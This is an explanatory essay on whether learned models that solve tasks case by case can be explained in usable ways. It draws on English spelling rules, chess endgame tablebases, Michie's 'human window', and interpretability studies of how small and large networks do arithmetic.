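# Can a learned solution be explained in a way people can use when it consists of a vast number of particular cases?

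## What does it mean for a correct solution to be a set of cases?

A learned model, such as a spam filter, translation service or chatbot, is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. These programs often give correct answers that nobody can explain, and the research field of explainable AI tries to explain them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) observes that technical work in the field tends to concentrate on the "rule" that links inputs to outputs. But there may be no such rule, or none short enough for a person to take in. A model can be right because training has fitted it to a great many particular cases, and then it is unclear what an explanation would consist of or what anyone could do with it.

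### Inside a learned model

Most learned models of current interest are neural networks. A network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ therefore outputs σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where σ is the fixed function and the w's are the weights, the part that training changes. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers feed in examples with known answers, a formula measures the error in the network's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce it. The researchers then test the network on examples they had held back, and generally keep it if it does well.

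Nobody writes down a method for the task at any stage of this process. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges says that the makers understand the mathematics of the network, the training procedure and the objective, because they had to write all three as code, but that they do not understand the result in any deep way. Anthropic said something similar about its Claude models in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), writing that their strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

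The makers can still read every number. The small network in *OTEANN* (Marjou, 2019), trained to convert between the sounds and spellings of words, has 9,589,536 adjustable numbers, called weights. Someone who read one per second, day and night, would finish in 111 days and still have no idea why the network spells a given word as it does. A single weight has no meaning that a reader could look up. It contributes a little to many answers, and each answer depends on many weights. Language models have billions of weights or more, and Gyges points out that when one writes a poem, every word depends on the request, the words already written, a small random factor and the exact value of every weight. A computer can trace these dependencies, but a summary of the trace tends to be either uninformative or still too long to take in.

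### A rule, a list, and English spelling

You can tell whether a whole number is even from its last digit. That rule takes one line and covers infinitely many numbers. *4 billion if statements* (2023) describes a program, written as a joke, that instead compares the input with 0, then with 1, then with 2, and so on, with an answer stored for each. An early version went up to 10 and printed nothing for 50. The final version covered every number that fits into 32 bits, which took about 4.2 billion comparisons and a 40-gigabyte file.

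The file is a *lookup table*, an explicit list that pairs each input with its answer. Yetman (2025) explains in *Representation in large language models* that a lookup table retrieves its answers rather than working them out. Any function with finitely many inputs can be written as a lookup table. But a table has no answers for inputs it doesn't list, so a multiplication table that runs to 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

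A stranger's telephone number has to be looked up in a list. The area code may follow from the address, but a caller has no way to work out the remaining digits, and memorising a million directory entries doesn't help predict the next one. Birthdays also have to be learned one by one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also derived a lower bound on such errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The bound depends on there being no pattern to learn. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contrasts such arbitrary facts with systematic ones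 like 17 < 252395, which a person can judge correctly without having seen that comparison before.

English spelling is less regular than the even numbers but more regular than telephone numbers. In the 1960s a team at Stanford University wrote rules for spelling American English from its sounds, based on where a sound falls in the syllable, whether the syllable is stressed, and which sounds are next to it. The sound *f*, for instance, is spelled "ph" after *s*, as in "sphere". *Searching Linguistics for Cues for the Teaching of Spelling* (Hodges and Rudorf, 1965) reports that a computer following these rules spelled 49% of about 17,000 words correctly and made a single error in another 37.2%. The rules picked the right letters for an individual sound 89.6% of the time, but if errors are independent, a word of six or seven sounds has only about an even chance of being spelled correctly.

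The computer wrote "plaground" for "playground" because its rule for putting "ay" at the end of a word did not apply in the middle of a compound. An extra rule about compounds would fix this and many similar errors. But no rule about sounds or word-building would fix "one", "acre" or "iron", and no rule based on sound alone can distinguish "bear" from "bare". Hodges and Rudorf concluded that pupils have to memorise the words that such rules don't cover.

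Marjou's network roughly measures how much of a spelling system follows rules and how much is a list of individual cases. Marjou trained it on 10,000 words from each system, then tested it on words it had not seen. For comparison, Marjou added two artificial scripts, one perfectly regular and one with letters assigned at random.

| Spelling system | Sound to spelling, % correct | Spelling to sound, % correct |
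|---|---|---|
| Artificial, fully regular | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Esperanto | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Russian | 41.3 | 97.2 |
| English | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| French | 28.0 | 79.6 |
| Artificial, random | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The English figure is lower than the Stanford one, but the two are not really comparable. The Stanford team tested its rules on the same words it had used to find them, while the network faced new words and had to learn all the other systems with the same weights. The rows for Russian and French are more interesting. The words are the same in both columns, and yet reading them is largely a matter of rule while writing them is much less so. Whether a task has a rule therefore depends on the question as well as on the subject matter. (French has several ways to write one sound, but a given group of letters usually has one pronunciation.)

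A *case-based solution* gets right answers from many separate input-to-output facts rather than from one rule that covers them all. Where a solution falls on the range depends on how much more it has to store as the number of inputs grows. The last-digit rule stays the same size however many numbers it is applied to, while a directory needs a new entry for each subscriber. A good speller falls in between, using a fixed set of rules and a list of exceptions that grows with the vocabulary.

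Much of the middle of the range consists of *heuristics*, simple rules that work for some inputs and fail for others. The rule behind "plaground" is one. Yetman gives the example of a driver who always turns right. This rule may lead to the school from many starting points in one town but fail as soon as roadworks block a turn. Learned models can pick up heuristics too. Yetman cites a 2019 study in which BERT, an early language model, was supposed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It relied partly on whether the second sentence reused the words of the first, a test by which "the doctor paid the lawyer" implies "the lawyer paid the doctor".

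A case-based solution can also handle some new inputs that resemble its stored cases. Yetman describes a toy translator that stores "kitten" with the French *chaton* and files words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. Given "kitty", which it has never stored, it finds the closest match and answers *chaton*, without using anything we would call a rule of translation. So a model that succeeds on new inputs must be more than an exact lookup table, but it may not be using a general rule.

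Whether a solution is a set of cases also depends on whether we mean the task or the program that performs it. Evenness has a one-line rule, but the 40-gigabyte file solves it case by case. A few lines of code generated that file using the ordinary arithmetic test for evenness. A solution can look like billions of separate facts and still have a short description that no one has noticed yet.

### Why an explanation may be missing

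There are four different reasons a person may have no explanation of a model. The owner may keep the model secret. The person may lack the training to follow an explanation that specialists have. Nobody may have found the explanation yet, or no short explanation may exist.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification of opacity in machine learning has three categories, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates as deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. The third category doesn't distinguish cases where nobody has found an explanation from cases where none exists. The 2018 paper holds that giving systems the capacity to explain themselves can address both illiteracy and the mismatch, but this assumes that there is an explanation to give.

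*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) comes closer by distinguishing opacity in practice, where a model has too many weights and connections for anyone to check, from opacity in principle, where no human may be in a position to understand it at all. Neither is quite the same as lacking a short explanation. A network with millions of weights might only report whether a number is even, and one line would then be enough to explain its answers. The paper's reason for opacity in principle is that training sets part of the program without a person overseeing it or knowing which parts came from where. This history explains why nobody has an explanation to begin with, but it doesn't settle whether someone could find one.

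It is hard to tell whether a short explanation is undiscovered or doesn't exist. Suppose an engineer receives the 40-gigabyte file without being told where it came from. Finding the pattern would prove that a short explanation of the answers exists, but giving up after a year would establish very little. Showing that no short explanation exists requires an argument about how far anyone could compress the model's behaviour. Chess endgame tablebases are among the correct solutions that may have no short explanation. They are computed tables that give the result and best moves for every position with a given set of pieces.

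Gyges predicts that explanations will fail in this way as systems improve. The argument is that if a system wastes nothing, the only correct explanation of anything it does is the whole system, which no one can understand if it is large. This conclusion is reasonable given the premise, but the premise is hard to meet. Marjou reports making no effort to shrink the spelling network, so the network may have unneeded parts and a shorter description than its list of weights.

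*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that nobody should take decision-makers' word that an algorithm is inscrutable, because they chose it and its opacity can help them escape accountability. A model that people can explain often performs nearly as well as an opaque one. Even when a model does resist explanation, its operators can often disclose other information that would help hold them to account.

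### What there is to explain

Suppose a spelling network hears the word "iron" and writes "iern". A person who asks why might want any of four things.

The person might want to know what in the input and the weights led to these letters, or how the model gets from any string of sounds to any string of letters. The 2018 paper on artificial explanations describes this as the difference between explaining an instance and explaining a mechanism. The difference is large for a lookup table. Explaining one output is easy because it only means pointing to one entry, but the person learns nothing from that entry about the next output.

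We can also ask why these examples and starting weights produced this network and not another. Stein and Raidl argue that the answer is obscure even to engineers with full access to the training process. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each adjustment affects the next, and the course of training is sensitive to the data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so some of the obscurity may be permanent. The finished model could still be explainable, because two training runs that no one can trace might both arrive at the last-digit rule.

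Finally, the person may be asking why English spells "iron" that way. Hodges and Rudorf trace the irregularities of English to borrowed words that kept their foreign spelling, shifts in pronunciation, printers' preferences and dictionary-makers' errors. This history could be true and well documented without explaining how the network works, and an engineer could trace every step by which the network produces "iron" without learning anything about how the word got its spelling.

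### Faithful and usable explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually produced the model's output. It is *human-usable* if it lets a person with ordinary time and memory predict, correct, contest or reproduce what the model does. The program with 4.2 billion comparisons shows that an explanation can have one property without the other. A printout of all its comparisons is faithful, but no one could read it. A child could use the explanation "It checks whether the last digit is even" to predict the program's answers, but that explanation is false because the program never looks at the last digit.

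The false account can mislead people about when the program fails. Until its author fixed a bug in how it read its input, the program reported that 4,200,000,000 is odd, and its answers were unreliable for numbers above 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion). Someone who trusted the last-digit account would have expected correct answers for those numbers, so the account was wrong about the cases where people most need an explanation to be right.

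Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its prediction (faithfulness) from how convincing people find it (plausibility). They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps its users. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works.

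*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly lists being meaningful to the recipient and accurate about the system as separate requirements. It notes that the two can conflict, since a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to most audiences, and a brief one may be clear but incomplete. Jacovi and Goldberg would give up on perfect faithfulness. Because an explanation approximates the model, it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs, so they propose asking how faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs.

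That is hard to measure, because two models can make the same predictions while reasoning differently. Jacovi and Goldberg find a working assumption in the literature that rules this out: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The 40-gigabyte evenness program is a counterexample. After its author's repair, it should agree with the last-digit rule on all 4.2 billion of its inputs, but it does no arithmetic.

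## What have people learned from complete tables of chess endgames?

An endgame is the last part of a chess game, when few pieces remain, and computers have built complete tablebases for many of them. Like the 40-gigabyte evenness program, a tablebase has a correct answer for every input it covers, but for many endgames nobody knows a short rule like the one for evenness. Chess players and computer scientists have been trying since the 1970s to learn something from these tables that a person could use at the board. Their efforts are an unusually clean test of what people can learn from a list of cases, because the tables are known to be correct and complete.

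### Working backwards from checkmate

Thomas Ströhlein introduced the technique in a doctoral thesis in 1970, and Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories developed it further. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells Thompson's explanation of how he built the table for king and queen against king and rook. If White has the queen, the steps are as follows.

1. The program generates every legal position with these four pieces, about 1.9 million in all.
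2. It finds the positions in which Black is already checkmated and marks them 0.
3. From each of these it takes back one White move, in every legal way. White can mate at once from the positions it arrives at, so it marks them 1.
4. From each position marked 1 it takes back one Black move. It marks the resulting position 2 only if every legal Black move there leads to a position that already has a mark.
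5. It repeats the last two steps with higher and higher numbers until no more positions can receive one.

White's positions and Black's get different treatment because White needs only one good move, while Black is lost only if every move is bad.

The run took half a day on a mainframe computer and assigned numbers to over 1.7 million positions, the highest being 61. The numbers are in half-moves (one turn by one player), so White can force mate within 31 moves from any winning position. A program playing White from the table picks the move that leads to the lowest number, and one playing Black picks the move that leads to the highest.

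In the remaining positions White has no forced win. Often Black can trade the rook for the queen immediately. Other draws are subtler, and players have known one of them for over two hundred years. In that one, the black rook keeps checking the white king from three neighbouring files. If the king steps onto the next file along, the rook pins the queen and wins it. If the king moves towards Black's king instead, the rook forces stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move. A reader can see from this explanation why White never escapes, whereas the table just has no number for the position. A program that plays from the table alone will even give up its queen for the rook in such a position, because the result is still a draw, while a human player would keep the queen and hope for a mistake.

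Every number in the table follows from earlier numbers and the rules of chess, without any chess player's judgement, so the table is correct if the program has no bugs. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, say that the only known way to validate a table is to check it against another built from scratch. They undertook this for king and two bishops against king and queen. Moving their software from one type of computer to another uncovered discrepancies that took five months to debug.

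Complete tables are possible only because endgames have relatively few positions. Friedel gives between 212 and 335 million for each five-piece endgame and five hundred trillion for the tables that go up to seven pieces. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* cites an estimate of 10⁵⁰ legal positions for the whole game. It also considers a table of replies for ordinary conversation, where a vocabulary of 1,024 words gives 2⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 50 words. The paper divides this total by four to allow for gibberish, which is far too small a reduction. Text that compresses to a quarter of its length leaves about 2¹²⁵ sequences, which would still require more than 10³⁷ entries.

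### Masters against the table

Chess masters used to regard queen against rook as a routine win, and against human opponents it generally was. At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, both International Masters, agreed to demonstrate the win while Thompson's table defended. They tried many times and could not do it. Van Emden and Vellino quote an account by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, who wrote that the two players naturally wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence. Neither the program nor Thompson could answer. The table paired positions with moves and contained nothing like a goal or a theme, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. (Michie put its size at about four million entries, roughly twice Friedel's figure, perhaps because he counted each arrangement once for each player's turn.)

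Other strong players did no better. Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, failed to win within 50 moves from a position that can be won in 31. Friedel also got Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov to try it together in a press room after a tournament round. They failed too, though their attempt was hurried. All these players had a heuristic that worked against the defences people put up, and nobody had faced any other kind of defence until the table existed.

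Then Friedel tried the endgame on a 14-year-old guest, Peter Leko, who later became a leading grandmaster. Leko was sure he could win, but he failed to beat the computer, like everyone else. That night he worked out the strategy in his head, lying in bed in the dark. At breakfast the next day he said he had found it, and he proved it with flawless play.

Leko found a *transferable strategy*, a method learned from some cases that lets a person handle cases not yet seen. He can have met only a tiny fraction of the 1.9 million positions that evening. This is an anecdote, and Friedel does not describe the strategy or say how many games Leko played to prove it. Still, Leko's success is hard to explain unless a person can learn a good part of what this table contains. The strategy explains the endgame but is not a faithful explanation of the program, which still chooses each move by looking it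 up. For someone who wants to win with a queen, an explanation of the endgame is more useful.

A player's strategy may not be easy to pass on, however. Michie and Hayes-Michie observe that experts are confident they can state the rules they work by, and that this confidence is usually misplaced. The more complex the skill, the more of it is intuitive and inaccessible even to the expert. A player can therefore have a strategy that nobody is able to write down.

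### Wins of 262 and 549 moves

Larger tables contain wins that seem to have no strategy. In 1991 Lewis Stiller used a computer to examine endgames with six pieces, including king, rook and knight against king and two knights. The title of ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* gives the number of positions in this endgame with White to move, and White wins 70.08% of them. The win from the hardest position Stiller found took 246 moves, with the first capture on move 243.

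Stiller's table measured the distance to a capture that leads to a simpler won endgame, not the distance to mate. When Thompson and Peter Karrer computed the distance to mate in 2000, the same position needed 262 moves. The number is higher because Black can sometimes delay mate by allowing the capture sooner. White's moves change too. At move 243 of Stiller's line, White makes the capture the line was leading to and misses a faster mate. The move a table lists as best is therefore best only by the measure its builder chose.

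The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through the 262 moves and found the experience eerie, comparing it to receiving the meaning of life in Estonian. He thought a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

In 2014 he wrote about a longer win, of 549 moves, which a team at Moscow State University had found for king, queen and pawn against king, rook, bishop and knight. He reckoned he could never understand at least 1,000 of the two sides' 1,097 moves. The black king wanders between corners, edges and centre with no apparent pattern, and the white king visits 52 of the 64 squares. The decisive position arrives quite suddenly after move 508.

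Krabbé proposed a test using the positions after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves. He argued that if White is making steady progress towards mate, it should at least be possible to put these five positions in the right order. He could not see how anyone would do so, because all five looked equally far from a win, and Black's pieces seemed, if anything, freer after 400 moves than after 200.

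This is a good test because it requires so little of the player. A player who can't find the best move may still be able to tell whether the position is improving, and without that ability has nothing to aim for. The evidence is limited, though, because Krabbé relied on his own judgment, already knew the answer, and did not give the positions to a panel of grandmasters. The win is also the longest in its endgame, and a player could have a workable plan for most positions in that endgame but be helpless in this one. Guy Haworth, who catalogues these records, compares such positions to Mount Everest and the Mariana Trench. He hopes that someone may yet explain the play in terms of chess principles, though Krabbé was doubtful.

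### Two bishops against a knight

The closest thing to a proper study of a person learning such an endgame concerns king and two bishops against king and knight. Players used to think this was generally a draw, but computers showed that the bishops win in more than 90% of positions. That result is itself something people have learned from a table. It can be stated in one sentence and applies to games nobody has played yet, but it doesn't show players how to win.

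John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie describe as the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this endgame as part of their research and was then tested on his play. In their December 1988 report, they wrote that he had been unable to master the whole endgame but had achieved "at least partial mastery". That wording indicates that study helped him, but it is too vague to show how much of the endgame he could win.

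They then moved on to two bishops against a queen, which they thought even harder for people to understand. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest wins in the table and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. Michie and Hayes-Michie supposed that the other ten were awed by the complexity of the problem, but those grandmasters may have had other reasons for not replying.

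A less formal test took place at the Linares tournament of 1992. *A Database as a Second* (a "second" is a player's assistant) describes how the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. During the break Timman prepared from published computer analysis of the endgame, and he went on to win. The paper presents this as an exception, since tables had until then had little effect on grandmaster play. Timman was playing a person, so he did not need to master the endgame against perfect defence. He learned from what analysts had written about the table, which suggests that a table's contents can reach players through other people's work even when the raw entries are no help.

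### The human window

Michie's idea of the *human window* applies to both Roycroft's difficulty and the masters' embarrassment in Toronto. He asked whether a person can understand why a program works (whether it is *intelligible*) and whether a person could carry it out (whether it is *executable*). A tablebase is executable, because someone could print it like a telephone directory and play perfectly by looking up each position. But the entries don't include reasons for the moves, and a correct move may look like a mistake even to a master.

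The opposite extreme is a program that stores only the rules of chess and searches every sequence of moves to the end of the game. Anyone who knows chess can understand this program and check that it is correct, but nobody can carry it out, because human short-term memory fails after a few moves and replies. The human window is the range of programs between these extremes that a person can both understand and carry out.

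In a small endgame such as king and pawn against king, a program can play perfectly with one table look-up per move, or it can store almost nothing and search. Van Emden and Vellino treat these extremes as the ends of a trade-off between memory and computation. M.R.B. Clarke reported a table for this endgame in 1977 with 98,304 entries (24 × 64 × 64, since symmetry halves the pawn's 48 possible squares and each king has 64). For queen against rook, van Emden and Vellino distinguish four ways of playing.

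| Way of playing | What the program stores | What it does at each move | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | A best move for every position | Looks up the position | No | Yes |
| Complete search | The rules of chess | Follows every line to the end | Yes | No |
| Rules for moves | Types of position, each with a move | Works out the type | If the types make sense to a person | Yes |
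| Rules for stages | Types of position, each with a short-term goal | Works out the goal, then searches for a way to reach it | Yes | Yes, if the stages are few |

A program can derive rules for moves from a table by collecting all the positions in which a given move is best and looking for features they share. It can then discard the positions and keep the features. Rules for stages come from a chess expert, who breaks the endgame into a series of smaller games. Reaching the goal of each one makes the rest easier. This reduces searching because the number of lines grows exponentially with their length. If each side has ten moves to choose from, looking 12 half-moves ahead means examining 10¹² lines, while three stages of four half-moves each require only 3 × 10⁴.

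Van Emden and Vellino argue that the in-between programs are also the cheapest to run. At first, a little extra computation makes a table much smaller, and a little extra memory makes a full search much faster, but both savings soon run out. The cheapest suitable computer would therefore have moderate memory and moderate processing power. They remark that using concepts that are meaningful to people saves money. They concede that for queen against rook this holds only in an idealised market, since the cheapest real computer can run any of the four programs.

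I think, though, that the argument shows less than its conclusion suggests.

 

Compressing the tables did not make the play easier to follow. According to Friedel, Eugene Nalimov's table format took an eighth of the space of earlier ones, and Ronald de Man's 2013 format took a seventh of that, partly by recording less about each position. A compact set of rules might likewise use features that no player would recognise. Researchers have to check separately for each task whether the program that needs the fewest computing resources falls inside the human window, and Michie treated it as an open question whether a given task has a window at all.

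Michie cared about this because of cases outside chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its human operators as supervisors who could override the system. The operators could not understand what the mill was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working better than they could have managed, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they needed to. Correct behaviour was not enough, because the supervisors also had to be able to tell it from a fault.

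### Turning tables into plans

Researchers have since tried to produce programs inside the window automatically. *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases* (Sadikov and Bratko, 2006) describes a method that starts from a complete table, such as that for king and rook against king or for queen against rook. The method divides the endgame into stages with different objectives, a step that van Emden and Vellino left to a chess expert. For each stage, it learns an evaluation function, a formula that scores positions by how well they serve that stage's objective. To play, the program looks a few moves ahead and heads for the positions with the best scores.

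Sadikov and Bratko deliberately seek play that reaches its goals reliably, as a human expert's does, "but not necessarily as quickly as possible". Giving up speed seems right, because the fastest win may depend on small details that differ from one position to the next, while a slower one can often follow the same few steps every time. Under the usual rules, however, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. This leaves some room for detours in queen against rook, where the longest win takes 31 moves, but none in the 262-move win.

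A formula that scores positions is still not quite something a person can use. Matej Guid and colleagues, including Sadikov and Bratko, went further and derived a teaching text from the table for mating with king, bishop and knight against a lone king. The text sets out an ordered series of goals, with example games. The process was only partly automatic. Where the program's rules went wrong, a chess expert explained what mattered in the position, and the program used the explanation to learn better rules. Chess teachers who read the text judged it suitable for pupils, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than pupils giving mate after reading it. Chess books had taught a method for this mate long before there were tables, so the text is not an example of a new strategy.

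### Why some endgames yield a strategy

The size of the table is a poor guide to whether an endgame has a strategy. King and three rooks against a lone king has five pieces, like two bishops against a knight, and its table also runs to many millions of positions. A beginner can win it after one lesson, because almost none of the differences between those positions matter to the method. One rook bars the enemy king from a row of squares, another gives check on the row where the king stands, and the king has to retreat towards the edge. Repeating this ends in mate. If the king attacks a rook, the rook moves to the far side of the board and continues the method from there.

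Unlike Krabbé, the beginner can see progress, because the king loses a row every move or two, well within the distance a person can look ahead. Dividing an endgame into stages provides signs of progress where they are less obvious, which probably explains why it has worked for queen against rook. In the 549-move win, Krabbé could see no sign of progress between positions a hundred moves apart. The table does contain a perfect measure of progress, the number of moves left until mate, but a person can't read that number off the board. A usable strategy needs a substitute that people can see and that is right often enough to be useful despite its exceptions.

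For some endgames no one has found a substitute, which could mean that none exists or that nobody has looked hard enough. Michie and Hayes-Michie's term "ultra-complex" does not distinguish these possibilities, since it applies to a problem area if no effective human concepts for it exist *or* if experts cannot construct any. They still hoped that programs would invent the missing concepts and then teach them to human experts, and they reported good progress with programs for the inventing. Success in the teaching is less certain, because players may be unable to recognise on the board a concept that is useful to a program.

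Queen against rook shows the risk of giving up early. A teenager managed perfect play in this endgame after a night's thought, although the masters' earlier play in Toronto might have suggested that it was beyond people. The longest wins have had much less attention. Krabbé noted that the endgames in Stiller's study had never occurred in a real game and probably never would, so a professional player has little reason to study them as Roycroft studied his bishops. Nobody has found a strategy for the 549-move win, which is some evidence that there isn't one, but the evidence would be stronger if many able people had tried.

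With a complete table, a computer can easily test a proposed strategy by playing it from every winning position against the best defence and counting the failures. Proving that no strategy exists is much harder. The program that builds a tablebase is always a short, exact description of it, but no person could run that program in their head. A proof would therefore have to concern strategies that people can use, and someone would first have to specify which features of a position a player can recognise and how many rules a player can remember. A computer could then test every such strategy against the table, at least if those limits were small enough. Even if all of them failed, a player who learned one new concept might still succeed.

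## Do neural networks learn general rules or many separate cases?

A tablebase is a list because its builders designed it as one. A trained network has no such design, so it could contain a compact rule, a large collection of cases or a mixture. Researchers can't tell which from correct answers alone, as the 40-gigabyte evenness program showed, so they look inside networks for a *mechanistic explanation*, an account of how a model's internal parts compute its output.

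### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in full how a small network does one kind of addition. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7, much as 4 hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. It is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it has only one layer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

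The network turns each number into an angle. At one of the speeds it uses, each step of 1 is 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6°. The number 100 lies at 140°, after twelve full turns, and 20 lies at 172°, after two. Adding the angles gives 312°, which is also the angle of 7.

The network does this with sines and cosines. It stores both for each number and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

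cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the speed, 2πk/113, with k = 14 in this example. For each possible answer c from 0 to 112, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.

With a single speed, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, each step is 44.6°, so eight steps fall only 3° short of a full turn, and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998 where the right answer 7 scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five speeds, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 35, the numbers 7 and 15 lie almost opposite each other, and 15 scores −0.99. If all five speeds counted equally, 7 would total 5 and 15 only about 1.4.

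Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Without the five speeds, it did no better than chance. Its error fell by 70% when they kept only those speeds in its final scores. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in its main layer with short formulas made of sines and cosines, which raised the error by only 3%.

Early in training, the network got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. The trigonometric method had been forming gradually for thousands of passes before the jump, and the memorised answers faded around the time of the jump. The cause seems to be *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks all the weights towards zero during training. The trigonometric method needs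 smaller weights than memorising the pairs does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never switched to the trigonometric method.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes a network trained on this task as having two competing parts, one that generalises and one that memorises, and hypothesises that no other part matters much to performance. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a different kind of network, an image generator that had learned to answer such sums with pictures.

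These results show that training can produce a compact rule, but they come from tiny networks trained on a single task with an exact solution. Even for these networks, dividing by 113 and taking the remainder is an easier way to predict the answers than following the faithful explanation of how the network computes them.

### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to continue text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four such models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights and gets 97% of these additions and 96% of the subtractions right.

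The researchers first looked for the parts of the model that matter. They ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the output of one part with what that part had produced for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer shifted from 158 towards 38, the part was important. They found that a few parts copy the two numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, where the later layers work out the answer. They then repeated the procedure on individual neurons in these later layers and ranked them by their average effect. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. Across 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations.

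To find out what a neuron does, the researchers plotted its activity for every pair of numbers. Many plots showed patterns a person can recognise, and they sorted these into five kinds.

| Kind of heuristic | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in some interval | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
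| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits | The result has a 5 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same | In a subtraction, the neuron raises the score of 0 |
| Several results | The result of a division is one of a few values | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". A program matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic. But the standard for a match was fairly loose. The problems that activate a neuron most had to overlap by only 60% with the problems that fit the heuristic, so a matched neuron could still depart from the heuristic quite often. The researchers also chose the categories by eye, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own concepts on a model this way.

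Two removal tests support the account. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic and gave the model problems that it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell more on problems that fit the heuristic, by an average of 29 points from 95%, than on other problems. In the second, they switched off the neurons of several heuristics that applied to a particular problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

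The heuristics' share of the model's accuracy is harder to determine. Nikankin and colleagues report that the parts they found reproduce 96% of the model's performance, but those parts include whole layers and the parts that copy the numbers, not just the labelled heuristics. Removing a neuron shows that the model depends on it, but not whether the label captures what the neuron contributes. Testing that requires replacing the neuron with the label's rule, as Nanda and colleagues did with their formulas.

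The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. A shortage of heuristics therefore does not seem to explain the errors. There was also no sign of grokking. In Pythia, the heuristics built up gradually from early in training, and no other method came before or after them.

### How heuristics can add up to a rule

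Several crude heuristics can combine to give an exact answer. For 226 − 68, one heuristic that places the result between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates, a second that gives 5 as the tens digit reduces them to ten, and a third that gives 8 as the last digit leaves only 158. A model with a complete set of such heuristics for every range and digit would get every subtraction right, and it would be reasonable to call its method an algorithm.

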